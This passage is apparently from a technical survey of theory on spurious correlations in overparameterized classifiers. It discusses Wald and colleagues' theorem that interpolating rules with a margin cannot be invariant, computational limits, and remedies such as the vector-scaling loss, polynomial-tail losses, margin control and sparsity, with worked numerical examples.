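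For invariance to be attainable, the two environments must also differ. At θ2 = 1 they would be identical, and no rule could distinguish the core direction from the spurious one. In the main text, Wald and colleagues assume that θ1 and θ2 differ by more than 0.1, and they cover smaller gaps in the appendix.

Proposition 1 spells out when interpolation precludes invariance. It sets σ² = 1/d, which gives a typical noise vector a length of 1, and requires

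r_c² ≤ c/N and r_s² ≤ c/N,

r_s²/r_c² ≥ C·(1 + √N2/(N1γ)),

d ≥ C′·N/(γ²·N1²·r_c²)·log(1/δ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and c, C and C′ are constants that do not depend on the problem. The values c = 1/64, C = 32 and C′ = 11,520 are enough for the main steps of the proof. With 900 training examples, each mean vector is then at most 1/240 as long as a typical noise vector. Such weak signals can still support accurate classification, because the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of only 1/√d.

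### Weights outside the span of the data

Let z_i be the i-th training input multiplied by its label. Any classifier of length 1 has the form

w = Σ β_i·z_i + w_⊥,

where w_⊥ is perpendicular to every training input. The sum lies in the span of the data, the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs. The component w_⊥ has no effect on the training predictions, but it could improve predictions on new data if it pointed along μ_c or against μ_s.

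A learning rule cannot aim w_⊥ in this way, because the data contain no information about which direction to choose. A rotation of the space that keeps every training input in place changes the parts of μ_c and μ_s outside the span, but leaves the probability of the data the same. Given the data, each of these parts is therefore equally likely to point in any direction within the remaining d − N dimensions.

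In high dimension, a fixed direction and a random one are almost perpendicular. For unit vectors in these directions, the absolute value of the inner product exceeds u with probability at most 2·exp(−(d − N)u²/2). When d − N is one million, the probability that it exceeds 0.005 is below one in 100,000. The contribution of w_⊥ to ⟨w,μ_c⟩ is therefore at most of order r_c/√(d − N), which is negligible when d is large enough.

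This step depends on the directions being random. If μ_c were the same vector in every problem, a rule could ignore the data and output μ_c. Choosing the directions at random models a learner's lack of prior knowledge about where the core feature lies.

### Why fitting the first environment adds spurious weight

The rest of the proof concerns the coefficients β_i. Let B1 be their sum over environment 1 and B2 their sum over environment 2. Every z_i contains μ_c once, and it contains μ_s once in environment 1 and θ2 times in environment 2. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to both means, so

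⟨w,μ_c⟩ ≈ r_c²·(B1 + B2),

⟨w,μ_s⟩ ≈ r_s²·(B1 + θ2·B2).

The robust error is at least 1/2 whenever ⟨w,μ_s⟩ ≥ ⟨w,μ_c⟩. The proof has to show that a margin of γ implies this inequality.

Because the noise vectors are also nearly perpendicular to one another, the weighted sum at a training point in environment 1 is approximately

⟨w,z_i⟩ ≈ β_i + r_c²·(B1 + B2) + r_s²·(B1 + θ2·B2).

The term β_i comes from the point's own noise, whose squared length is about 1. The other two terms come from the shared signals, which are weak. Each point's margin is therefore approximately β_i, so every β_i has to be at least about γ, and B1 is at least about N1γ. Fitting the noise of each example in environment 1 adds a small multiple of that example to w, which also adds some of μ_s.

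Environment 2 can offset this spurious weight only if θ2 is negative. Since w has length 1, the squares of the coefficients sum to about 1 at most, and B2 is therefore at most about √N2. For negative θ2, this gives

B1 + θ2·B2 ≥ N1γ − |θ2|·√N2.

If θ2 is zero or positive, the rough bound is simply N1γ.

This sketch needs a correction when γ is small. The shared terms can then exceed γ, so a point can have the required margin even if its own coefficient is zero or negative. Wald and colleagues therefore bound the sum of the coefficients instead of each one separately. Adding up the margin conditions for all N1 points in environment 1 gives approximately

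N1γ ≤ (1 + N1·r_c² + N1·r_s²)·B1 + N1·(r_c² + θ2·r_s²)·B2.

At θ2 = 0, the second term is at most N1·r_c²·√(2N2), because the proof allows the squared coefficients to sum to as much as 2. The condition on r_s²/r_c² keeps this term much smaller than N1γ. Since both signals are weak, the factor in front of B1 is close to 1, so B1 must still be close to N1γ or larger. Wald and colleagues derive their bound from the Lagrange dual of minimizing B1 + θ2·B2. They give the points in environment 1 equal multipliers, which amounts to adding up these conditions.

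The full proof subtracts three error terms from N1γ: one for the shared core signal, one for noise vectors that are not exactly perpendicular, and one for the offset from environment 2. The conditions of the proposition keep each of them below N1γ/6. A further factor of 1/2 leaves

B1 + θ2·B2 ≥ N1γ/4.

The offset from environment 2 contributes √(8·N2)·|θ2|, which is √8 times the rough estimate. Requiring this term to be at most N1γ/6 gives |θ2| ≤ N1γ/√(288·N2), where 288 = 6² × 8. This is the theorem's limit on negative θ2.

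Spurious weight alone does not make the robust error reach 1/2, because the classifier could have more core weight. Environment 2 can supply some. Its coefficients add up to √(8·N2) to B1 + B2 beyond what they add to B1 + θ2·B2. Including the remaining noise terms, Wald and colleagues obtain

⟨w,μ_c⟩/⟨w,μ_s⟩ ≤ (r_c²/r_s²)·(3 + 22.6·√N2/(N1γ)).

The right-hand side is below 1 if r_s²/r_c² is at least 32·(1 + √N2/(N1γ)), which is the condition in the proposition with C = 32. The spurious signal has to be stronger than the core signal because environment 2 can contribute core weight even when it cannot cancel the spurious weight.

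### An example with 900 training points

Suppose N1 = 800, N2 = 100, θ1 = 1, θ2 = 0 and r_s = 2r_c. If all the coefficients are equal, B1 is eight times B2, and the ratio of spurious to core weight is

⟨w,μ_s⟩/⟨w,μ_c⟩ ≈ 4 × 800/900 ≈ 3.6.

The factor 4 is r_s²/r_c². The normalized margin is about 1/√900 = 0.033. This is close to the maximum because, for a fixed sum of squares, the smallest coefficient is largest when all the coefficients are equal.

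A rule that knows the environments can do better by giving the examples in environment 2 larger coefficients. They contain μ_c but not μ_s. The following table ignores the shared signals in the margin, which are small if both means are as weak as the proposition requires:

| Coefficients in environment 2, relative to environment 1 | Ratio of spurious to core weight | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|
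| Equal | 3.6 | 0.033 |
| 8 times larger | 2.0 | 0.012 |
| 24 times larger | 1.0 | 0.004 |
| 100 times larger | 0.3 | 0.001 |

A factor of 8 gives the two environments equal total weight, but the ratio falls to 1 only at a factor of 24. At that factor, the robust error is still about 1/2, and the margin is about an eighth of its value for equal coefficients. Reducing the spurious weight further requires a smaller margin, because w has a fixed length and larger coefficients in environment 2 leave less of it for fitting the 800 points in environment 1.

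For 900 points, the theorem allows γ to be at most 1/120, or about 0.0083. At this margin, the coefficients in environment 2 can be at most about 12 times as large as those in environment 1, and the ratio is still 1.6. By this estimate, every rule that achieves the margin fails even with r_s = 2r_c.

The proof does not cover this example. At γ = 1/120, √N2/(N1γ) is 1.5, so with C = 32 the proposition requires r_s²/r_c² to be at least 80, which means r_s must be at least about nine times r_c. The approximate count gives the same formula with a constant of about 1 instead of 32, so a ratio r_s/r_c of about 1.6 would be enough. Most of the difference probably arises because the proof was not written to obtain the best constants. Wald and colleagues ran simulations with these sample sizes and r_s = 2r_c, and several interpolating methods had poor robust accuracy.

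The required dimension is much less realistic. With r_s² = 1/(64·900), r_c² = r_s²/80 and a failure probability of 1%, the last condition of the proposition requires about five trillion coordinates for 900 examples. The simulations suggest that the failure begins at far lower dimensions, but the theorem does not establish at what dimension it begins.

### A margin fixed before the problem

Theorem 1 fixes a margin γ and then gives a problem on which any rule that achieves that margin fails with high probability. As γ decreases, the problem has to change. With 800 and 100 training points and θ2 = 0, the proof requires r_s to be about 9 times r_c at γ = 0.0083, 21 times at γ = 0.001 and more than 60 times at γ = 0.0001. The theorem therefore does not imply that every separator fails on a given problem, or even that every separator a rule could learn fails on it.

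The case θ2 = 0 is an exception, because a rule can then interpolate and be nearly invariant. One such rule ignores environment 1 and averages the inputs of environment 2, each multiplied by its label. The result is μ_c plus the average of 100 noise vectors, and in a high enough dimension it has a very small robust error. The 800 points in environment 1 are new data for this rule, so if its error on new data is below one in 100,000, it labels all 800 correctly with a probability above 99%. It also fits the 100 points it averaged, since each has a positive coefficient of its own.

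This does not contradict the theorem, because the rule's margin is too small for the theorem to apply. The rule classifies environment 1 using only the core signal, with a normalized margin of about r_c²·√N2. With the constants above, the conditions of Proposition 1 keep this margin below γ/2,048. Choosing a smaller γ does not make the theorem apply to the rule either, because the theorem then concerns a problem with a weaker core signal, where the rule's margin is even smaller.

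The exception limits how far the result extends. Wald and colleagues believe that it "essentially precludes any interpolating learning rule from being consistently invariant". Their argument supports this for rules with a guaranteed minimum margin but, at least at θ2 = 0, not for rules that only have to reach zero training error. They required a positive margin because a model of unlimited capacity can memorize the label of each training point and apply any rule to all other inputs, so a statement about such classifiers would have little to do with learning.

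A positive θ2 makes it much harder to avoid the spurious direction while fitting the data. At θ2 = 0.5, the label-multiplied inputs average to μ_c + μ_s in environment 1 and to μ_c + 0.5μ_s in environment 2, plus noise. Subtracting half of the first average from the second cancels μ_s and leaves 0.5μ_c plus noise. A linear classifier with this difference as its weight vector is accurate on new examples from either environment if d is large enough.

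However, this classifier mislabels all 800 training points in environment 1. Each of these points has a coefficient of −0.5/800, so its own noise lowers its weighted sum by about 0.0006. The core signal raises the sum by only 0.5r_c², which is less than 0.0000003 under the conditions of the proposition. Subtracting these points removes the spurious direction but also reverses the predictions on them. A rule that must label them correctly therefore cannot use this subtraction, even though the resulting classifier would label almost all new points correctly.

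### Invariant separators that a rule cannot find

Wald and colleagues show that some invariant classifiers still fit the training data in the problems where interpolation fails. The classifier w = μ_c is exactly invariant, and because the attainable robust error is ε, it mislabels a random point with a probability of at most ε. If ε is below 1/(100N), this classifier fits all N training points with a probability above 99%.

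The normalized margin of μ_c is about r_c, which can be smaller than γ. In the example with r_s about nine times r_c, it is only about 0.0005, compared with γ = 0.0083. But another nearly invariant classifier has a much larger margin. It is

w = μ_c + the average of the label-multiplied noise vectors.

Like the ordinary average, this classifier memorizes each training point slightly, but it contains none of the spurious mean. Its normalized margin exceeds 1/(4√N) with high probability, so it satisfies the margin condition for every γ that the theorem allows.

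Computing it requires subtracting μ_s from the examples in environment 1 and θ2·μ_s from those in environment 2, but a learner does not know μ_s. When both signals are as weak as the proposition requires, the span of the data contains less than about 2% of the squared length of μ_s. The rest lies in dimensions where the data give no information about its direction. To remove μ_s, a rule would have to choose w_⊥ correctly in those dimensions, and the argument about random directions shows that the probability of this is negligible.

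The data from the two environments are therefore enough to learn an accurate, nearly invariant classifier, but not one that also has margin γ. Wald and colleagues showed numerically that invariant separators exist by removing μ_s from the simulated training inputs before fitting a linear model. In high dimension, this model interpolated and had high robust accuracy.

This also explains why more computing time would not help. Even a rule that searched through every separator of the training set could not identify the invariant one. The number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio limit what can be learned from the training set, and more optimization changes neither.

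### How far the theorem extends

The condition on θ2 excludes many problems in which the second environment reverses the spurious correlation. With 800 and 100 training points and γ = 1/120, θ2 has to be greater than about −0.04. The approximate coefficient count suggests that the spurious weight is positive for any θ2 above about −0.69, so the proof again does not cover a wide range, from about −0.69 to −0.04. Below about −0.69, environment 2 can cancel the spurious weight while the classifier keeps the required margin.

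At θ2 = −1, for instance, the second environment plays the role of the minority groups in Sagawa and colleagues' work. A rule can give each of the 100 examples in environment 2 eight times the coefficient of an example in environment 1, which makes B1 and B2 equal and the spurious weight approximately zero. The normalized margin is about 0.012, larger than the largest γ in the theorem. This interpolating rule has a low robust error when d is large, so the theorem's conclusion would be false here.

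For the result to hold at every θ2 from −1 to 1, the condition becomes

N2 ≤ N1²·γ²/288.

Even at the largest allowed γ, N1 must then be roughly 4,600 times N2. Both sample sizes must exceed 65, so environment 1 needs at least about 300,000 examples. By the approximate count, a ratio above 16 to 1 already forces the classifier to put some weight on the spurious feature at this γ, but the robust error reaches 1/2 only if the spurious signal is also strong enough. The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues also needed a large imbalance, about 2,000 to 1.

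The theorem covers balanced data (N1 = N2) only if the second environment's correlation is positive, absent or very slightly negative. At the largest value of γ, θ2 must be greater than about −0.01, and the proof then requires r_s to be almost 15 times r_c. Wald and colleagues say that the two lengths can be of the same order when N2 is small enough for the result to hold at every θ2, but even then the constants in their proof make r_s nearly six times r_c.

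A strong spurious signal is plausible in some applications, since a hospital-specific mark on an X-ray can be easier to detect than a disease. The proof depends just as much on both signals being weak relative to the noise. If r_c is large compared with 1/√N, a classifier can get a substantial margin from the core signal alone. It then doesn't need to memorize every training point, and the coefficient argument no longer applies.

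The theorem also assumes linear classifiers, exactly two training environments and no prior knowledge of the directions. A third environment with a negative θ could allow a rule to cancel the spurious weight. Someone who knows even the approximate direction of μ_s can reduce its weight without inferring that direction from the training sample. Such knowledge could come from pretraining on other data, or from data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples to teach a model that certain changes do not affect the label. Wald and colleagues explicitly leave aside invariances that a developer can build in through augmentation or a special architecture.

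They argue that the linear case is still informative because a reasonable method should succeed there. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a claim that an interpolating method always learns invariant features. It is less useful for predicting whether a particular neural network will fail, because it doesn't cover the features that a network learns or already has from pretraining.

### Nonlinear models and limits on computation

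Wald and colleagues expected their result to extend to nonlinear classifiers but left this to future work. As of 2026, no one appears to have published such an extension or disputed the theorem in print. The closest theoretical work on nonlinear models studies particular training procedures. *Feature contamination* (2024) analyses how stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small sample of the data, changes a network's weights on core and background features. *Complexity Matters* (2024) studies how networks learn core features when spurious ones are also present. These results can explain why a common procedure fails, but they don't show whether a different interpolating procedure would succeed.

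Computation can also be an obstacle, even when the data are sufficient to identify the invariant direction. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which a learner could find this direction from a moderate number of examples but would probably need an impractical amount of computation. The input has many ordinary coordinates and one spurious coordinate. The label depends on the ordinary coordinates only through a hidden weighted sum of a few of them. The spurious coordinate is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiple differs between environments.

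An exhaustive search can score every candidate direction by how well it predicts the label and how much its relation to the label changes between environments. Zhou and colleagues prove that this search finds the hidden direction from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but its running time grows exponentially. They also prove that any polynomial-time method with a fixed level of accuracy would solve the problem of finding a hidden direction with few nonzero coordinates, which they assume is hard. The construction needs only two environments.

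The result depends on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues motivate it with the planted clique problem, the task of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, but they do not claim that the hardness of planted clique implies the assumption. The main difficulty in their construction is finding the few relevant coordinates among the ordinary ones. Recognizing that the extra coordinate is spurious is comparatively easy, because its covariance with the label differs between environments.

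The impossibility result of Wald and colleagues holds even for rules with unlimited computing time, but in their setting a simple algorithm learns a nearly invariant classifier if it does not have to achieve margin γ. The construction of Zhou and colleagues restricts only fast rules, whether or not they interpolate. A method that gives up perfect fitting can therefore avoid the first limit and still face the second.

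Zhou and colleagues also studied how accurately any method can estimate the invariant directions in a linear-Gaussian model. With one such direction and sufficiently diverse environments, the smallest achievable squared error is proportional to (d − 1) divided by the total number of examples. No method can therefore estimate the direction accurately when d is much larger than the number of examples, as it is in the theorem of Wald and colleagues.

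A classifier can still have a low robust error without recovering the core direction. At θ2 = 0, the average over environment 2 is nearly perpendicular to μ_c, because the average noise vector is far longer than μ_c. This average still predicts well because its noise is almost perpendicular to every new input, while the small core component has the same sign each time.

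## Proofs that a changed loss or norm can select a better separator

A training procedure that does not maximize the ordinary margin might reach a separator with low worst-group error in problems that the impossibility theorem does not cover. Multiplying the logits by a different factor in each group changes the separator that training converges to, whereas reweighting the logistic loss does not.

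### The vector-scaling loss

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proposed the vector-scaling loss, or VS loss:

ω·log(1 + exp(−Δ·y·f(x) + ι)).

Here f(x) is the model's output, which equals ⟨w,x⟩ for a linear classifier. Each group has its own weight ω, multiplier Δ and offset ι. Setting ω = Δ = 1 and ι = 0 gives the logistic loss. Reweighting changes only ω, while additive logit adjustment, an earlier remedy for unequal group sizes, changes only ι.

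Late in training, z = y·f(x) is large at every training point, and the loss is close to

exp(−(Δz − ι − log ω)).

The weight and the offset only shift Δz, so they have no effect in the limit, as with ordinary reweighting. The multiplier acts in proportion to z. If Δ is 1 for the majority and 1/5 for the minority, a minority point needs a weighted sum five times as large to reach an equally small loss. The limiting separator is therefore the shortest w with

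Δ·y⟨w,x⟩ ≥ 1

at every training point. This requires a weighted sum of at least 1 from majority points and at least ρ from minority points, up to a common scale, where ρ is the majority's multiplier divided by the minority's. A smaller multiplier thus gives the minority a larger margin.

Kini and colleagues proved this for all linearly separable data. They considered the vector w that minimizes the total VS loss among all vectors of length at most R, and showed that its direction converges to that of the unequal-margin solution as R grows. They proved a similar result for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

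The weight and the offset still matter early in training. At w = 0 with ι = 0, each example pulls w toward its label-multiplied input with a strength proportional to ωΔ, so a small multiplier weakens the minority's pull at first. With equal weights, 95 majority points, 5 minority points and multipliers of 1 and 1/19, the minority's total pull is 1/361 of the majority's. A larger weight or offset for the minority can compensate. In simulations by Kini and colleagues, adding either one made the error fall orders of magnitude faster than using the multipliers alone.

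### Unequal margins in the hundred-point example

In the example with 95 majority and 5 minority points, the max-margin classifier gets every new minority point wrong. Demanding a weighted sum of 1 from majority points and ρ from minority points changes the squared norm, for core weight c and spurious weight s, to

101c² + 101s² + 108cs − (114 + 6ρ)c − (190 − 10ρ)s + 95 + 5ρ².

The minimum is at

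c = (2508 + 2292ρ)/29140 and s = (26068 − 2668ρ)/29140.

All the private weights remain positive for the ratios in this table, so the formulas are exact:

| Margin ratio ρ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error on new majority points | Error on new minority points | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0% | 100% | 0.237 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 20% | 20% | 0.069 |
| 9.8 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 20% | 20% | 0.045 |
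| 19 | 1.58 | −0.85 | 20% | 20% | 0.024 |
| 100 | 7.95 | −8.26 | 100% | 0% | 0.005 |

When ρ exceeds 4.75, the core weight becomes larger than the spurious weight, and the worst-group error falls from 100% to 20%. This threshold comes from the 23 points on which the two coordinates disagree. The spurious coordinate is right on 19 of them, all in the majority, and the core coordinate is right on the other 4, all in the minority. The two weights are equal when the total margin required on the 4 minority points equals the total required on the 19 majority points, which happens when 4ρ = 19.

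The spurious weight is zero only at ρ ≈ 9.8, so a classifier can have low worst-group error without being exactly invariant. At larger ratios the spurious weight is negative, and above ρ = 76 it outweighs the core weight, so the classifier gets every new majority point wrong. The ratio of the group sizes, 19, is well inside the range that gives low worst-group error.

This method requires knowing which training points are in the minority, but not which coordinate is spurious. Choosing ρ also requires measuring performance by group, because average error on data with the original mix of groups would favor ρ = 1. Kini and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a Gaussian model with two groups of unequal size. As the margin ratio increased from 1, the gap between the groups' error rates shrank while the average error rose.

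They also tested the loss on Waterbirds with a deep network, to which their linear theorem does not apply. After 300 passes through the training data, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with additive adjustment and 76.7% with the VS loss. Group DRO reached 75.2%, and combining it with the VS loss gave 78.9%. The largest group was about 61 times the size of the smallest, but their multipliers differed by a factor of only about 3.4.

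### A bound on worst-group error

The theorem of Kini and colleagues identifies the limiting separator but does not say whether that separator is accurate when spurious features are present. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, answered this for the Gaussian model with σ = 1. The majority examples come from θ = 1 and the minority examples from θ = −1. Two numbers describe the signals:

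R₊ = ‖μ_c‖² + ‖μ_s‖² and R₋ = ‖μ_c‖² − ‖μ_s‖².

For n training examples in d dimensions and a failure probability δ, their conditions are:

- The core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one: R₋ ≥ 0.
- The sample is large enough: n ≥ C·log(1/δ).
- The core signal is not too weak: ‖μ_c‖² ≥ C·log(n/δ).
- The dimension is high: d ≥ C·R₊·n and d ≥ C·n²·log(n/δ).
- Each group's multiplier lies between half and twice that group's share of the training data.
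- The product ω·exp(ι) is larger for the minority than for the majority, by the square of the ratio of their multipliers.

C is a sufficiently large constant that they do not specify. Gradient descent starts from zero weights, with small steps, on an exponential version of the loss, ω·exp(−Δz + ι). With probability at least 1 − δ, the limiting classifier then satisfies

worst-group error ≤ Q(cR₊/√d),

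where c is a positive constant. The bound tends to zero if R₊ grows faster than √d. It does not depend on the ratio of the group sizes.

The condition on ω and ι balances the two groups' total contributions to the gradient at the start of training. With 95 and 5 points and multipliers in the ratio 19 to 1, it multiplies the minority's contribution by 361, which cancels the factor of 1/361. The proof then shows that these contributions stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training.

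An approximate calculation explains why this balance matters. As in the proof of the impossibility theorem, each training point enters w with a coefficient roughly proportional to the margin demanded from it. Let B_maj and B_min be the sums of these coefficients over the two groups. Two label-multiplied examples from the same group share a signal of R₊, and two from different groups share R₋. The signal on a new minority example is therefore

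B_min·R₊ + B_maj·R₋.

If the margin ratio equals the ratio of group sizes, the two sums are equal, and the signal becomes 2B‖μ_c‖², where B is their common value. The spurious mean cancels. Dividing by the length of w, which comes mostly from noise, gives an error of about

Q(2‖μ_c‖²·√(n_min/d))

when the minority is small. Unlike the proved bound, this estimate improves with the number of minority examples. The bound of Behnia and colleagues is of the same order as the error of a classifier that simply adds one label-multiplied example from each group.

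Additive adjustment leaves the coefficients roughly equal across the training set, so the minority contributes only in proportion to its size. For any choice of ω and ι with Δ = 1, Behnia and colleagues proved that the worst-group error is at least

Q( cR₊·√(n/d)·(1/τ + R₋/R₊ + c₁·√(log(n/δ)/R₊)) ),

where τ is the number of majority examples per minority example and c₁ is another constant. The error can remain high if the minority is small and the spurious signal is nearly as strong as the core one, since τ is then large and R₋/R₊ is small.

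Suppose d is one million and R₊ is 3,000, with core and spurious signals of equal strength. If 2 of 100 training examples are in the minority, the approximate calculation gives the max-margin classifier an error of about 25% on new minority examples. With a margin ratio of 49, the calculated error is below 0.1% in both groups. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so we can't tell whether it covers these numbers.

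The theorem does not depend on τ, but in practice τ must be small enough that the training set contains at least one minority example. Behnia and colleagues illustrate the contrast between the VS loss and additive adjustment with n = d^(1/8) and τ = d^(5/16), which would leave less than one minority example. The contrast still holds with n = d^(1/4), τ = d^(3/16), R₊ = d^(9/16) and R₋ = 0. The number of minority examples then grows as d^(1/16), and the bound for the VS loss tends to zero while the bound for additive adjustment does not.

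Behnia and colleagues also allowed each training label to be flipped with a small probability ξ. The VS loss still leads to a classifier that fits every label, including the wrong ones, and its worst-group error is at most ξ + Q(cR₊/√d), so overfitting can be benign for both groups at once.

### Compatibility with the impossibility theorem

Behnia and colleagues prove that an interpolating rule can succeed in the same Gaussian model in which Wald and colleagues prove that interpolating rules fail. Both theorems give the learner the group or environment of every training example, and both require signals that are weak compared with the length of a noise vector. They differ in the relative strength of the signals and in the environments they allow:

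| Second environment | Core signal at least as strong | Spurious signal stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation reversed (θ2 = −1) | VS loss succeeds (Behnia and colleagues) | Neither theorem, unless the second environment is very small |
| Correlation absent or positive (θ2 ≥ 0) | Neither theorem | Interpolation with margin γ fails if the spurious signal is strong enough (Wald and colleagues) |

No problem satisfies the conditions of both theorems, because one requires ‖μ_c‖ ≥ ‖μ_s‖ and the other requires ‖μ_s‖ > ‖μ_c‖. At θ2 = −1, the impossibility theorem of Wald and colleagues applies only if the normalized margin γ is at least about 17·√N2/N1. With the margin ratio set to the ratio of group sizes, the VS loss leads to a separator whose normalized margin is about √N2/N1, so the theorem does not rule it out even when the reversed environment is tiny and the spurious signal is very strong.

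Neither theorem settles the case where the minority is reversed and the spurious signal is stronger. The approximate calculation suggests that the VS loss can succeed there, since the spurious mean cancels when B_maj = B_min. But the proof of Behnia and colleagues only keeps B_maj and B_min within a constant factor of each other, which is not enough to guarantee success. If B_maj = 4B_min, the signal on new minority examples is positive only when ‖μ_s‖² is less than 5/3 of ‖μ_c‖². As the imbalance grows, this limit approaches 1, which corresponds to the theorem's condition R₋ ≥ 0.

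A second gap concerns problems where the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one and no environment reverses the spurious correlation. When θ2 ≥ 0, positive coefficients cannot cancel the spurious mean, so larger minority margins can reduce the spurious weight but not remove it. The classifier may still have a low robust error because its core weight exceeds its spurious weight.

### Losses with polynomial tails

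Another way to restore the effect of reweighting is to replace the exponential tail of the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, used a loss that, once z is above a chosen point, has the form

1/(z + constant)^α,

with α > 0. For linearly separable data and small enough steps, they proved that gradient descent converges to the direction of length 1 that separates the data and minimizes

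Σ ω_i / (y_i⟨w,x_i⟩)^α.

The weights remain in the limit because ω/z^α equals 1/(z/ω^(1/α))^α. Multiplying this loss by ω therefore rescales z instead of shifting it.

The weights have to be larger than one would expect from the ratio of group sizes. If each training point gets its margin mainly from its own noise, fixing the length of w roughly fixes the sum of the squared margins. Minimizing Σ ω_i/z_i^α under that constraint makes each margin z_i proportional to ω_i^(1/(α+2)), where ω_i is the point's weight. With α = 1, the margin grows only as the cube root of the weight, so a margin ratio of τ requires a weight ratio of τ³.

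By the same rule, the core weight in the hundred-point example with α = 1 exceeds the spurious weight only if minority points are weighted by more than 4.75³, or about 107. The classifier still misclassifies every new minority point when that weight is 19, but reaches the 20% error rate in both groups when it is 19³ = 6,859.

Wang and colleagues proved error bounds for a different problem, in which one class has τ times as many training examples as the other but both are equally common at test time. The class means are perpendicular and have the same length ‖μ‖. For α = 1 and a minority weight between τ³/2 and 2τ³, the test error is at most

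exp(−c·n·‖μ‖⁴/(τd))

with high probability, for a sufficiently high dimension and strong signal. In the same problem with Gaussian noise, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if τ exceeds a constant times ‖μ‖²·√(n/d). These bounds do not cover spurious features, although the result on the limiting direction applies to any separable data.

To test the polynomial loss on data with a spurious feature, Wang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish blond from dark hair on 2% of the CelebA photographs, in which hair color correlates with gender. The smallest of the four groups defined by hair color and gender had 33 training examples. In networks trained well past zero training error, reweighting the examples improved test accuracy with the polynomial loss but had little effect with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which has an exponential tail. Squaring the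 example weights improved accuracy further. The test set had equal numbers from each group, so this accuracy is an average over groups, not the accuracy on the worst group.

Like the VS loss, this method requires a group label for each training example and a setting for how strongly to favor the minority. It may be of little use if nobody has recorded the spurious attribute.

### Uniform margins without group labels

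In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which the core feature determines the label, so the spurious feature adds no information. They showed that in a linear version, the preference for a large margin can make a classifier depend more on the spurious feature than on the core one, even without overparameterization. They proposed margin control, a family of losses that encourage all training points to have the same margin.

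A four-point example shows how this can help. Each point below is an input multiplied by its label, with core, spurious and noise coordinates in that order. The majority points are (1, 3, −1), (1, 3, 0) and (1, 3, 1), and the minority point is (1, −3, 6). The max-margin weights are about (0.27, 0.34, 0.29), so the spurious coordinate gets more weight than the core one. These weights classify all four training points correctly, with weighted sums of 1, 1.29, 1.58 and 1, but they misclassify a new minority point without noise, (1, −3, 0), whose sum is −0.74.

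If every sum has to be exactly 1, the first two points force the noise weight to be zero, and the minority point then forces the spurious weight to be zero, so the only solution is (1, 0, 0). The procedure finds the core coordinate without group labels because only that coordinate contributes the same amount to every training point's sum.

Uniform margins are much less informative in an overparameterized model. In the hundred-point example, the max-margin classifier already gives every training point a sum of 1, so encouraging uniform margins does not favor a better classifier over it. Puli and colleagues report that margin control reduced reliance on spurious features in several vision and language tasks, but the linear argument does not explain such a result for networks that can give every training point the same margin by memorizing the data.

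### Sparse classifiers and meaningful coordinates

A learner can also prefer classifiers that use few features. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call a classifier k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the d input features. They assume that a k-sparse classifier f gives the correct label everywhere. Their theorem concerns every k-sparse classifier h, from a chosen class of functions that also contains f, that fits all N training examples. If

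N ≥ C·(V + k·log d)/ε · log(1/(δε)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every such h has an error of at most ε in training and in certain new environments. V is the VC dimension of the allowed functions of k features, which is the largest number of points that these functions can label in every possible way.

The guarantee covers environments in which the features used by f or h have the same joint distribution as in training, while all other features can change arbitrarily. Matching only the features of f is not enough. Suppose the label equals x₁, and x₂ is 0 throughout training. A classifier that predicts x₁ when x₂ = 0 and the opposite label when x₂ = 1 fits the training data, but it is always wrong in an environment where x₂ is always 1. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for distributions that only partly overlap on the relevant features. If every sufficiently likely event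 in the new environment is at least r times as likely in training, the required number of examples grows roughly as 1/r.

The first bound depends on the number of features, d, only through log d, so the theorem can apply when d is far larger than N. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because Aaronson and colleagues assume that the input coordinates are meaningful. Wald and colleagues draw μ_c and μ_s in random directions, so a rule has no short list of candidates to compare.

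The difference is large even in the problem with 800 and 100 training examples, θ2 = 0 and five trillion dimensions. A learner that knows μ_c and μ_s each lie along a single coordinate axis can average the label-multiplied examples of environment 2 in each coordinate. The core coordinate has a mean of about 0.0005, more than a thousand times the largest average that noise would typically produce in any other coordinate. The learner can find the spurious coordinate in the same way from environment 1, remove it, and use the noise in the remaining coordinates to reach the required margin. The theorem's conclusion would be false for this learner, although the examples carry no more signal than before.

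Aaronson and colleagues also replace individual features with an unknown k-dimensional subspace, so that the result no longer depends on the choice of coordinates. Their bound then requires many more examples, because even linear classifiers that use a single direction have VC dimension d, and the number of examples required is proportional to d. The bound is therefore uninformative when d is much larger than N.

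Sparsity does not always favor the core feature. In the hundred-point example, the sparsest separator has six nonzero weights, one on the spurious coordinate and five on the private coordinates of the minority points. A separator that uses the core coordinate needs 21, one on that coordinate and 20 to memorize the points on which it is wrong. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that some sparse classifier makes no errors.

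Another theorem drops that assumption and bounds the error of the sparse classifier with the lowest training error. If that classifier can use only one feature and the data have the same proportions as the hundred-point example, it would use the spurious coordinate, which is wrong on 5% of training points, while the core coordinate is wrong on 20%. Its test error is 50% if the two groups are equally common at test time. The theorem's bound is about 98%, which is correct but too loose to be much use.

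Aaronson and colleagues tested sparsity on US census data by predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regression on people in California and tested it on people in Texas. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights controlled how many of the 711 columns the model used. Accuracy in Texas, averaged over the two classes, peaked at 86.8% with about 101 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 702. Accuracy on held-out Californian data stayed near 87.6% over the same range.

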